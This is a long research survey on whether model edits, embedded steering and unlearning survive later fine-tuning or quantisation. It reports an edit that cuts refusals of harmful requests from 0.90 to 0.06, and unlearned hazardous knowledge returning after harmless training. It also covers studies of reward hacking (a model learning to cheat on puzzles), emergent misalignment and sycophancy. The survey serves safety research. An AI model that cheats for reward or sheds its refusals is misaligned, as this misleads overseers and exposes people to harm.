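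Real keys use nearly every direction a little, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as empty if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the preserved keys use it, is below 0.01. This makes the guarantee approximate, and some layers have few empty directions. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) applied AlphaEdit to a 12-layer model and had to raise the threshold from 0.02 to 0.1 because one layer had no null space at 0.02. The projection still helps a great deal. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits worked on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, compared with 65.7% of MEMIT's. However, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit.

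### Edited facts and original facts under the same training

All these success rates are for models tested right after editing. Wen and Zhang (2025) then fine-tuned the edited models in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a later version of the retention study mentioned earlier. They took 50 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL got right and replaced each with a false one, for example that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5. For comparison, they used 100 unedited facts that the model also got right.

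They edited facts using ROME, MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, which uses a second network trained in advance to turn a new fact into a weight change. They continued each edit until it worked, so every method had a 100% success rate before the later fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the edited models on web text, short factual statements, film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, or instructions with answers. To keep this training from contradicting or reinforcing the tested facts, they removed texts that shared keywords with them.

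The model retained around 80% of the original facts after each kind of training, and generally a smaller share of the edited ones. ROME and MEMIT did worst on three of the four tasks, but ROME did best on short factual statements, perhaps because this training data had the same format as the edits. When Wen and Zhang repeated the instruction training on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, it retained 37.4% of the facts edited with ROME, 63.4% of those edited with single-layer fine-tuning and 81.5% of those edited with MALMEN. It retained about 82% of the original facts in each case.

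Wen and Zhang warn against concluding that MALMEN's facts are as durable as the original ones, even though similar shares of both survived. The share of original facts fell from 100% to about 80% at the editing step and then barely changed, while the share of MALMEN's facts fell from 100% to 81.5% during fine-tuning. The early fall is puzzling because ROME changed only one fact at a time, which shouldn't erase a fifth of a model's unrelated knowledge. An unedited model also kept about the same share after fine-tuning, so it is hard to say how much of the loss editing caused.

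Fine-tuning seldom brought the old answer back. In one case, the ROME edit did lasting damage to the old fact even though the new one didn't last. The original model gave "Microsoft" a probability of 25.8% as the developer of Windows Mobile, and the edited model gave "Apple" 99.2%. After less than half a pass through the web text, "Apple" had fallen to 29.7%. By the end of training, "Intel" was the most likely answer at 24.7%, and neither "Apple" nor "Microsoft" was among the top three.

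### Whether the comparison is fair

The comparison between edited and original facts depends on how well the model had learned each before fine-tuning. Measured by average probability, the edited facts had a large advantage. They averaged above 99%, while the original facts averaged between 40% and 60%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

It is easy to raise the probability of an answer to one particular prompt. The original facts had appeared in many different sentences during pretraining, and Wen and Zhang think this is why they lasted. The edited facts were also false, and each had to displace an answer that the model favoured by a clear margin, while the original facts had no similar competition.

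A fairer test would teach the model new, true facts through varied sentences and compare these with edits. Without that test, the problem could be the hand-designed formula, or it could be learning a fact late and from very little text. Single-layer fine-tuning doesn't use a hand-designed formula, and it still lost over a third of its facts in Llama 3. MALMEN, which learns how to edit, did best on that model, as Sutton would predict. But MALMEN changed the last six layers, while ROME changed layer 6, so the position of the edit could explain some of the difference.

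Whether an edit survives fine-tuning seems to depend on which layers are trained. In one experiment, Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then fine-tuned only later layers. Retention improved as they froze more layers, and when they trained only those after layer 40, the model retained edited facts as well as it retained original ones. In another experiment, they edited layer 10 and trained a window of five layers. The model forgot most edits when the window was centred on layer 10. Training stopped at the same score each time, so the better retention wasn't due to learning less of the new task. But models with more frozen layers needed longer training, and a developer who has edited many layers may have few left to train.

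### What 254 combinations show

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested far more combinations, 254 in all, in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, the published version of the similarly titled 2025 paper mentioned earlier. They made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, another method that uses a second network. They then fine-tuned the models on commonsense questions or on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. They either trained all the weights or used LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

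Fine-tuning made most edits less effective. The largest drop on zsRE under LoRA fine-tuning was in Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, where success fell from 93.23% to 50.45%. Full fine-tuning reduced success on the same edits to 24.36%. Models with more edits usually lost a larger share of them. When GPT-J was edited with MEMIT and then fine-tuned with LoRA, success fell from 99% to 89% with 100 edits and from 97% to 67% with 10,000.

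The averages for zsRE, which cover MEMIT and AlphaEdit and all three numbers of edits, differ enormously between models:

| Model | Weights | Edit success lost to full fine-tuning | Average loss over all three kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 35.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 74.4% | 39.9% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger models retain edits better, but their results give this little support. Llama 2 is more than four times the size of GPT2-XL and lost about as much. GPT-J is slightly smaller than Llama 2 and lost far less. The researchers suggest that GPT-J's larger MLP matrices might protect its edits, which is possible, but the models also differ in architecture and training data. Full fine-tuning damages edits more than LoRA does in Llama 2, but much less in GPT-J.

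The editing method mattered as much as the model. Full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL left MEMIT's edits working slightly better than before, while AlphaEdit's score fell from 97.2% to 18.0% with 100 edits and from 93.1% to 24.7% with 1,000. Meng and colleagues had measured 22.2% on zsRE for the same model without any edits, so almost none of AlphaEdit's edits can have survived. Some correct answers after training are ones the model already knew before editing, so a score of 50% can mean that fewer than half the edits survived.

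### Counting the edits that flip

An overall success rate can hide a lot of turnover, so Cheng and colleagues also define an edit flip ratio:

EFR = (edits that worked before fine-tuning but fail after it) / (edits that worked before fine-tuning)

Suppose 80 of 100 edits work at first. Fine-tuning breaks 10 of these, but 5 that had failed start working. The success rate falls by 5 points, to 75%, while the flip ratio is 10/80, or 12.5%.

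Edits sometimes start to work only after fine-tuning. One edit was meant to make a model say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English. The edited model answered "United States" at first, and answered "English" only after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues think that edits made in the same batch had interfered with one another, and that fine-tuning erased some of the interference. In the examples they examined by hand, common words such as "English" and "piano" tended to last, while rare ones such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, tended to disappear. When an edit disappeared, the old answer often didn't return, as in the Windows Mobile case. For example, one edit changed an engraver's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

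The published flip ratios seem inconsistent with the success rates. The abstract reports that 25.27% of AlphaEdit's successful edits to GPT-J stopped working, a figure that comes from the run with 10,000 edits followed by LoRA. But success in that run fell from 89.81% to 49.97%, so at least 44% of the working edits must have failed if both figures use the same measure of success. One measure may give credit for partly correct answers. Either way, the abstract alone makes edits look more durable than the main results suggest.

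### Why null-space edits might be exposed

AlphaEdit's edits were usually the more fragile, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that its safeguard is the cause. The safeguard confines edits to the null space, which existing knowledge hardly uses, so they have little effect on the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Fine-tuning can therefore overwrite them without increasing the loss much.

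This explanation seems incomplete. Plain gradient descent changes W by adding multiples of gkᵀ, where k is a key from the training text and g describes how the layer's output should change. If no key in the training text has a component in the null space, nothing in training protects the edit, but training also doesn't change the part of W that holds it. The edit can fail only if the new text's keys have components in directions that the Wikipedia sample's keys didn't, or if training alters earlier layers so that the subject's own key changes.

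The second possibility would weaken AlphaEdit's edits especially, because they respond only to the rarely used part of a key. Suppose training moved the Space Needle's key in the two-entry example from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5). AlphaEdit's contribution to the second entry of the value would fall from 2 to 1, while ROME's would fall from 2 to 1.2. This difference is small, but it would grow if the rarely used part of the key shrank further.

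Cheng and colleagues have some evidence that edits can fail even when the edited weights don't change. After making 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, they trained only the layers they hadn't edited, and success on CounterFact still fell from 96% to 72%. The SOLAR model with the short answers showed the same split between weights and behaviour. Training only the edited layers reduced success to 66%.

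Cheng and colleagues report 98% edit success after training all the layers, which would mean the training did little or no harm, but this figure may be an error. Their main results for the same model, editor and number of edits are 66% after LoRA and 61% after DoRA, and 98% is their figure for GPT2-XL after DoRA. With 1,000 edits, the supposed Llama 2 result of 90.55% also matches the GPT2-XL result exactly. They explain the apparent lack of harm by saying that an edit relies on several layers working together, and that training fewer layers means changing each of them more. If the main results are used instead, that explanation isn't needed, because training every layer removes at least as many edits as training some of them. Sparing the edited layers then helps a little, which agrees with Wen and Zhang.

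### Edited image generators

Researchers have edited facts in diffusion models, which generate images from a text prompt, as well as in language models. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited diffusion models and then fine-tuned most of them on pictures in the style of the manga series *Naruto* or on a few photographs of particular objects and pets. They conclude that edits generally fail to persist, but their results are more mixed.

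One edit was meant to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 show men and women equally often for prompts such as "CEO". The average score over six professions was 0.77 before the edit and 0.55 after it, where 0.5 appears to mean an even split. After four kinds of fine-tuning, the average was between 0.49 and 0.61, still much closer to the edited model than to the original. Individual professions moved further. With LoRA, hairdressers went from 0.63 to 0.78, most of the way back to their original 0.83, and teachers went from 0.53 to 0.24.

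Some of this movement is probably noise, since He and colleagues generated only 30 images per profession. Chance alone would make two batches of 30 from the same evenly balanced model differ by about 0.10 on average. The average change after three of the four kinds of training was 0.115.

Edits to how things look, or to who holds a role, also lasted fairly well in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where 75–84% worked after fine-tuning with LoRA or DoRA. Only 17–49% worked in the larger SDXL, but edits had been less successful there even before fine-tuning.

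An edit to remove violence, nudity and other unsafe content did worse. On 50 risky prompts, people judged 10 of the original model's images unsafe and 2 of the edited model's. The count rose to 11 after LoRA, 8 after full fine-tuning and 5 after DoRA. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter blacked out seven of the edited model's images and fewer after training, which may explain part of the rise. The filter can't explain the result in FLUX, a newer model that had no blacked-out images, where the count fell from 11 to 3 with the edit and rose to 7 after fine-tuning.

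### Facts kept outside the weights

Another option is to leave the model's weights alone and store the new facts in a separate memory. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a codebook to one layer. When the model makes a mistake, their program saves the activation entering that layer as a key. It then trains a replacement for the layer's output until the model answers correctly, and stores the replacement with the key and a radius. If the incoming activation for a later prompt is within the radius of the nearest key, the stored output replaces the layer's own. Otherwise the model runs normally.

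Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, keep a second copy, W′, of one MLP matrix and write the edits only into the copy. To choose between the two, their program calculates

‖a(W′ − W)‖

where a is the activation entering the matrix, written as a row. This measures how much the outputs of the two matrices differ for the prompt. If the result is higher than the lowest score recorded for any edited prompt, the model uses the copy.

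These lookups can be unreliable even before fine-tuning. In the WISE experiments, after 1,000 edits to Llama 2, GRACE gave the right answer to 93% of the edited prompts but only 8% of rephrased ones, while WISE scored 77% and 72%. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) finds that GRACE disturbs unrelated answers less than the other established methods it tests, but also handles rephrasing poorly. *ALOE* (2026) reports that GRACE activates on almost no rephrased prompts. WISE did worse in *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), where only about 30% of tokens went to the correct memory.

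Fine-tuning can't erase a codebook, but it may stop the lookup from matching. GRACE's keys are activations from the old model. If training changes any earlier layer, the same question will produce a different activation, and if the shift is larger than the radius, GRACE won't use the stored answer. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved activations much further than editing did, at every layer in GPT2-XL and Llama 2. A lookup that misses most rephrasings might well miss the original question after a shift of that size. WISE has an additional weakness, because its score depends on W. If training changes W but not the copy, every prompt's score will change while the cut-off stays the same.

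Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) note in *MEMOIR* that their memory method can recognise an edited prompt because the layers before the memory are frozen. The method compares which entries of the activation are largest and accepts partial matches to catch rephrasings, so it might tolerate light training of those layers. No one seems to have published tests of any of these lookups on a model fine-tuned after editing.

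If a lookup did fail, it might not be hard to repair. A developer who had kept the corrected prompts could run them through the new model and save new keys. The stored outputs might also need retraining, because the layers that take them as input would have changed. Hartvigsen and colleagues designed GRACE for quick fixes between larger rounds of retraining, so its edits may not have needed to survive one.

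## Behaviours removed or amplified in the weights, and how they return

ROME and its successors change a model's output about one subject at a time, whereas embedded steering changes a general behaviour, such as answer length. Embedded steering produces an ordinary model file that runs at the usual speed and needs no extra code. But anyone who downloads the file can train it further, and the new behaviour may then disappear, as SOLAR's short answers did.

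### Writing a direction into a matrix

To find a direction for brevity, Glass and colleagues recorded a model's activations on prompts that invite long answers, with and without an added request for a very brief summary, and took the difference of means. Call the resulting unit direction d. Suppose a matrix W in some layer turns an input z into the vector h = Wz, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Removing the component of h along d gives

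h − d(dᵀh) = Wz − ddᵀWz = (W − ddᵀW)z

The last expression is a new matrix multiplied by the same input, so a developer can compute this matrix once and save it in place of W. Adding a strength a gives a formula for removal,

W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

and one for amplification,

W′ = W + a·ddᵀW

Removal with a = 1 deletes the direction from everything the matrix writes, and smaller values only weaken it. To remove the direction from the whole residual stream, the developer has to change every matrix that writes to the stream: the token embedding, the attention output matrices and the second matrix of each MLP component. To make answers shorter, the developer has to amplify a direction instead.

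Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) now represents brevity, and W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns every input unchanged. Amplification with a = 0.5 changes the rows to (1.18, 0.24) and (0.24, 1.32). The input (10, 5) now produces (13, 9) instead of (10, 5), which raises the output's component along d from 10 to 15. The input (4, −3) has no component along d, so it still produces (4, −3).

Glass and colleagues point out that amplification can't create a behaviour that was absent. It also enlarges negative components, so in principle it could lengthen an answer when the model is already likely to give a long one. Steering with a fixed vector avoids both problems because it adds the same amount whatever the activation.

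The change ddᵀW has rank one, like ROME's, but it acts on any input that already made the matrix write along d, so it affects all kinds of prompts. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns a steering vector into a separate rank-one change for each component of the network, with inputs and strength chosen so that each change acts mainly where it is relevant. *MidSteer* (2026) applies the removal formula to the output matrices of attention layers, in image generators as well as language models.

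### Why a constant vector doesn't fit

A steering vector v turns h into h + v. For a change ΔW to the weight matrix to do the same, ΔWz would have to equal v for every input z. But doubling z doubles ΔWz while v stays the same, so no ΔW can meet this condition. This is why Glass and colleagues say that a constant offset can't be absorbed into the weights.

Zhu and Khalili (2026) state in *WAQS* that a linear layer can absorb an intervention if and only if the intervention is affine, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. The fixed vector goes into the layer's bias, a list of numbers that some layers add to their output. A developer can therefore make a steering vector permanent in a model whose layers have biases. Llama models normally leave biases out of the matrices that write to the residual stream, so a developer would have to add them there.

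Zhu and Khalili use this to embed a more flexible kind of steering. They train a quadratic function to score how strongly an activation expresses a concept:

f(h) = hᵀAh + wᵀh + b

They then move h in the direction that raises the score fastest, 2Ah + w. This direction is an affine function of h, so the whole intervention fits into a matrix and a bias. Amplifying a single direction d is a special case where the score is half the square of h's component along d. They also prove that no smooth score more complicated than a quadratic gives an affine intervention, so steering with such a score has to run alongside the model.

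### Two behaviours and two kinds of training

Besides the brevity edit, Glass and colleagues tested a second edit on the same five models, which have 3 to 14 billion weights. It lowered the refusal rate, the share of 100 harmful requests that a model declined. They chose the refusal rate partly because it is easy to measure. Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, and it agreed with a simple search for stock phrases on 92.4% of 3,000 replies.

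Amplifying brevity at full strength in every layer produced broken text, so the researchers used a program to test 200 combinations of strengths for different layers, looking for shorter answers with little change in how the model continued ordinary prompts.

They then trained all the weights of each edited model in two separate ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. RLHF used prompts from a dataset Anthropic published, with a similarly small share of harmful requests, and a reward model that gave low scores to answers that complied with those requests.

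The refusal edit cut the average refusal rate from 0.90 to 0.06. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.61, but after RLHF it was 0.07. The brevity edit shortened the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. The average was 68.6 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and 59.4 after RLHF.

To compare models, Glass and colleagues define a preservation score:

P = (original − after training) / (original − after edit)

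A score of 1 means the effect survived in full, and 0 means the model behaves as it did before the edit. Llama-3.1-8B refused 0.96 of the requests originally, 0.01 after the edit and 0.51 after supervised fine-tuning. Its score is (0.96 − 0.51)/(0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47, so training undid slightly more than half of the effect. A score falls below 0 if training pushes the behaviour past where it started, and rises above 1 if training strengthens the edit's effect.

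| Model | Refusal, after supervised fine-tuning | Refusal, after RLHF | Brevity, after supervised fine-tuning | Brevity, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

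Glass and colleagues think that a behaviour returns to the extent that training reinforces it. The roughly 260 refusals in the OpenOrca examples directly taught the models to refuse, while few examples specifically rewarded long answers. This fits the averages, but it can't be the whole explanation, because SOLAR lost its brevity completely on the same data. Qwen's low brevity score is weaker evidence, because its answers averaged only 30.8 tokens before the edit and 17.1 after, so an increase of about 10 tokens undid most of the effect.

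They also trained the unedited models as a check. After RLHF alone, answers averaged 95.9 tokens, compared with 59.4 for the edited models, so the edit was still keeping answers short. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the average refusal rate only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.94. SOLAR's rate rose more, from 0.60 to 0.79. The edited SOLAR reached only 0.62 after the same training, so some of the edit's effect may have remained even though its preservation score is below zero.

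There is no matching check for brevity after supervised fine-tuning. The two Llama models with 8 billion weights gave shorter answers after this training than they had with the edit alone, which suggests that the training itself may shorten answers. If so, the average score of 0.73 overstates how well the edit lasted.

The results also don't show that RLHF generally preserves edits better than supervised fine-tuning. The two kinds of training used different data, and supervised fine-tuning ran for 1,024 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, compared with about 420 steps at 10⁻⁶ for RLHF. RLHF may have preserved the edits mainly because its fewer steps and lower learning rate changed the weights less. Glass and colleagues didn't vary the number of opposing examples, so the minimum needed to bring a behaviour back is unknown. They also didn't train a model to be brief in the ordinary way and put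 it through the same fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether embedded edits are more or less durable than learned behaviours.

### Recovery without reversal

Even where the behaviour came back, training had reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, a figure that comes from comparing two sets of changes. If E is the change that the edit made to the weights and U is the change that later training made, the fraction reversed is

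−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If the edit lowered a single weight by 2 and training raised it by 0.01, for example, training has reversed 0.5% of the edit. The average over all 20 runs was 0.09%. The highest figure came from SOLAR's refusal edit after supervised fine-tuning, which was also the run where behaviour recovered most.

Training changed the matrix 2.9 times as much along the edited direction d as along random directions, on average, but it didn't restore what the edit had removed. Restoring it would mean adding back the original row dᵀW, which records how strongly each entry of the input pushes the matrix's output along d. In the six runs where Glass and colleagues compared the row that training added with the original one, the two rows had an average cosine similarity of just 0.071, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated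 patterns.

Glass and colleagues conclude that the behaviour came back by other routes, which they haven't traced. However, they measured changes only in the attention and MLP matrices that held the edits. Applying the edit a second time could help settle this. If amplifying d again no longer shortened SOLAR's answers, their length must have stopped depending on d. They expect this result but haven't tested it.

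A toy model can illustrate how a behaviour might return in full while the edit barely moves. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real network. Let the strength of a behaviour be the sum of N weights that all count equally:

y = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N

Suppose the strength of a behaviour, y, is the sum of N weights. At first w₁ is 1 and the others are 0, so w₁ produces the whole behaviour. An editor sets w₁ to 0, which reduces y to 0. Later training rewards the behaviour by penalising the squared error (1 − y)². Each weight affects y equally, so gradient descent raises them all by the same amount at every step. By the time y is back to 1, each weight has risen by 1/N. If N is 100, w₁ is now 0.01, so training has fully restored the behaviour but reversed only 1% of the edit.

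Gradient descent updates an edited weight by the same rule as any other. Freezing w₁ wouldn't protect the edit either, because the other 99 weights would each rise by 1/99 instead. Something similar may explain why fact edits in Llama 2 failed even when Cheng and colleagues trained only the layers they hadn't edited. In the toy model, as in Glass and colleagues' work, the outcome depends on what training rewards. If the training loss doesn't depend on y, the gradient is zero and the behaviour stays off.

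In real networks, some weights have far more influence than others, and gradient descent changes the influential ones more. If the edited weights had been much more influential than the rest, training would probably have reversed more of the edit. It reversed very little, which suggests that many other weights could produce the same behaviour. Some training methods try to block these alternatives in advance. Recovery of this kind needs further training, whereas some models can recover from steering within a single response.

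### Unlearned knowledge after harmless training

Changes that training makes can wear off in much the same way. Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as copyrighted text or dangerous technical information, while keeping everything else. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen the data.

Most unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the text it should forget. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to treat that text as a bad answer. Representation misdirection (RMU) trains the model to produce activations close to random vectors when it processes the text. In all three methods, people choose the objective and use gradient descent to find the weights. If unlearned knowledge also returns, computing changes by formula can't be the only reason that edits fail to last.

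In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on six unrelated tasks, including school mathematics and sorting news stories by topic. They measured forgetting as the share of questions about hazardous subjects that a model got wrong. In a separate test, they measured how closely a model could reproduce news articles it should have forgotten. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied a series of removal requests to the model Yi-6B and then fine-tuned it on unrelated text.

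Glass and colleagues' formula gives a preservation score for each result. The last row comes from Xu and colleagues and the others from Wang and colleagues.

| What the researchers measured | Original | After unlearning | After unrelated training | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Zephyr-7B with RMU | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Wrong answers, Zephyr-7B with NPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
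| Wrong answers, Llama-3-8B with NPO | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Word-for-word recall of news, NPO | 58.40 | 2.53 | 57.27 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy on forgotten text, Yi-6B | 78.9 | 27.8 | 31.5 | 0.93 |

The scores cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so there is no typical rate at which forgotten knowledge returns. NPO alone scored from 0.02 to 0.73, depending on the test. The figures for wrong answers are averages over several points during fine-tuning, so they somewhat understate how much knowledge had returned by the end.

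The best result in the table also lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on text it should have kept, from 65.5% to 51.4%, and Xu and colleagues say only that the forgetting seems irreversible. After a single, milder removal request, the model's internal representations were nearly the same as before, and a short round of training on the forgotten text restored most of the lost accuracy. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that most unlearning suppresses knowledge without erasing it. However, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) fine-tuned several unlearned models on Wikipedia text and found that they still had much less knowledge of the removed subjects than the original model.

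Researchers disagree about which kinds of harmless data bring unlearned knowledge back. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that recovery was stronger when the new training text overlapped more with the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so some models had trained for more steps than others. When they trained every model for the same number of steps and compared the best scores reached during training, most of the difference disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, training on meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much knowledge as training on descriptions of the characters. The filler can't have taught the model anything about Harry Potter, so the answers must still have been in the weights.

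Yoon and colleagues think the form of the fine-tuning sentences matters more than their topic. They took a version of Llama 2 trained on facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget 10 of them. They then fine-tuned it either on other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the different authors' names brought back the forgotten names within a few steps, while training on other questions about the forgotten authors didn't bring them back at all.

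This training plausibly rewarded the model for answering a certain kind of question with a name, and so strengthened whatever the unlearning had suppressed. If so, the effect resembles the return of refusals in Glass and colleagues' models, where a few hundred examples also brought back refusals of many other requests.

Unlearning and embedded edits may still differ in what happens to the weights. Wang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of −0.41 between the weight change made by NPO and the change made by later fine-tuning, so fine-tuning partly reversed NPO's change. Glass and colleagues found almost no such reversal for embedded edits. The two results are hard to compare because cosine similarity measures only direction, and the fraction reversed also depends on the size of the change.

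How well unlearning lasts depends on more than how far it moves a model's weights. Some researchers have argued that moving the weights further from the original makes forgotten knowledge harder to recover. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) objects that random damage would also move the weights a long way. On this view, unlearning lasts when it changes the weights that the forgotten knowledge depends on and spares the others.

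### What happens when a developer rounds the weights

A model can also regain knowledge through quantisation, without further training. Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision, usually in 8 or 4 bits, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models that had unlearned either BBC news stories or the Harry Potter novels. When the unlearning method also tried to preserve other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantising to 8 bits changed little.

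In one case, unlearning lowered a model's score for continuing passages from the novels word for word, from 99.8 to 13.0. The forgetting looked complete at full precision, since a comparison model trained without the novels scored 14.3. Rounding the unlearned model's weights to 8 bits left the score at 12.4, but rounding them to 4 bits raised it to 75.6.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the changes. Unlearning typically uses a low learning rate, often 10⁻⁵ or less, to avoid harming the rest of the model. If the largest weight in a group is 200, for example, the 4-bit values are 25 apart, and every weight from −12.5 to 12.5 rounds to zero. If unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 5, rounding would erase the difference. The 8-bit values are only about 1.6 apart, so the same two weights would round to 3.1 and 4.7. *QUAIL* (2026) argues more generally that a weight that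 changes by less than half the gap between values will often round to the same value as before.

This explanation is probably incomplete. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, a change of 2 moves about 8% of them across a boundary, and each of those shifts by a full 25, so the average change across all the weights is still 2. Rounding may concentrate the unlearning into large jumps in a few weights instead of deleting it, and the forgetting may depend on a finer pattern than those jumps can reproduce.

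Bigger changes survive rounding better, but they can do more damage. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate on the parts of the network most relevant to the forgotten text. One model that had previously recovered much of the Harry Potter text after 4-bit rounding then recovered none of it. With another unlearning method, the same approach cut the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2.

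Barros (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, made forgetting more durable by putting all the changes into LoRA matrices, which made the changes larger and more concentrated. *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose effects largely held at both 8 and 4 bits, though 4-bit rounding made the models somewhat worse in general. So low precision doesn't always bring unlearned knowledge back, and a developer has to test the compressed model itself.

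Glass and colleagues warn that quantisation might also weaken embedded steering, but they didn't test it. A rough calculation shows why it might. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, a typical entry of a unit direction is about 1/64. An edit with a = 1 therefore changes a typical weight by roughly 1/64 of its size. This is far less than the gap between 4-bit values, so most weights would round to the same value with or without the edit. But the small changes all push the output along a single direction, so the few weights among thousands that did round differently might together be enough to keep the answers short.

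## Interventions built into training

SOLAR's long answers came back while the edit was still in its weights, because training had restored the behaviour by another route. Some researchers intervene earlier, while the model is learning. They try to keep an unwanted behaviour out of the weights, or to confine it to weights that a developer can delete afterwards. The effect first has to last once the intervention stops and the model runs normally. Only some of the main experiments also test whether it survives further training.

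### Removing a concept or supplying it

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) applies directional ablation during fine-tuning. A researcher chooses a direction d for an unwanted concept, and the program ablates d at certain layers. Later layers receive nothing along d, so they can't learn to rely on it. Earlier layers can't learn to write more along d, because the ablation removes whatever they add there before it can affect the loss. The program stops ablating when training ends.

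Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced CAFT in 2025 and used it against emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They reported about a tenfold drop in those answers, with no loss of performance on the training task. This probably worked because a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general. If the training data had required the concept of malice, training would have had to rebuild it outside the removed direction d.

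Preventative steering pushes a model toward an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) computed persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. They added a trait's vector to the activations while fine-tuning a model on data that would normally teach that trait, then removed the vector after training. Because the vector already moves the model's outputs toward those in the data, training has less error to correct by changing the weights.

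Suppose the strength of a trait is w + s, where w comes from the weights and s from the steering vector, and training minimises the squared error (1 − w − s)². Without steering, training raises w from 0 to 1. With s = 1, the error is zero from the start, so w stays at 0 and the trait vanishes when the researcher removes the vector. With s = 0.6, w rises to 0.4, and that much of the trait remains after removal. With s = 1.3, w falls to −0.3, and the model ends up with less of the trait than it began with. A real trait is unlikely to be a single number, so one vector will seldom exactly cancel the error on every training example. The method also may not protect the model from later training. In this toy case, training on the same data again without the vector would raise w to 1.

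Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested preventative steering against reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles that it could appear to solve by cheating. Without intervention, it learned to cheat on most attempts. Their steering vector was a difference of means between attempts that cheated and attempts that didn't. Adding it during training and removing it afterwards made cheating less common but didn't eliminate it. The model also solved fewer puzzles than one trained with gradient routing. This is an outside test of preventative steering, but the researchers were proposing gradient routing as a rival method.

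### Why projecting out the gradient may fail

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from 2026, proposes a rule for all such methods, which is that they shouldn't fight gradient descent. Its example is a text that does basic arithmetic in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts teaches a model both arithmetic and pirate talk. By comparing the gradient with the directions in an SAE's dictionary, a developer can see which concepts an update would strengthen. The obvious way to keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate is to remove the pirate direction d from the gradient g before each update:

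g′ = g − (d · g)d

Goodfire argues that this projection eventually fails because the model learns a new way to express the concept. The projection changes only the update, so the model still makes an error on every pirate word, and training keeps reducing that error through the remaining directions.

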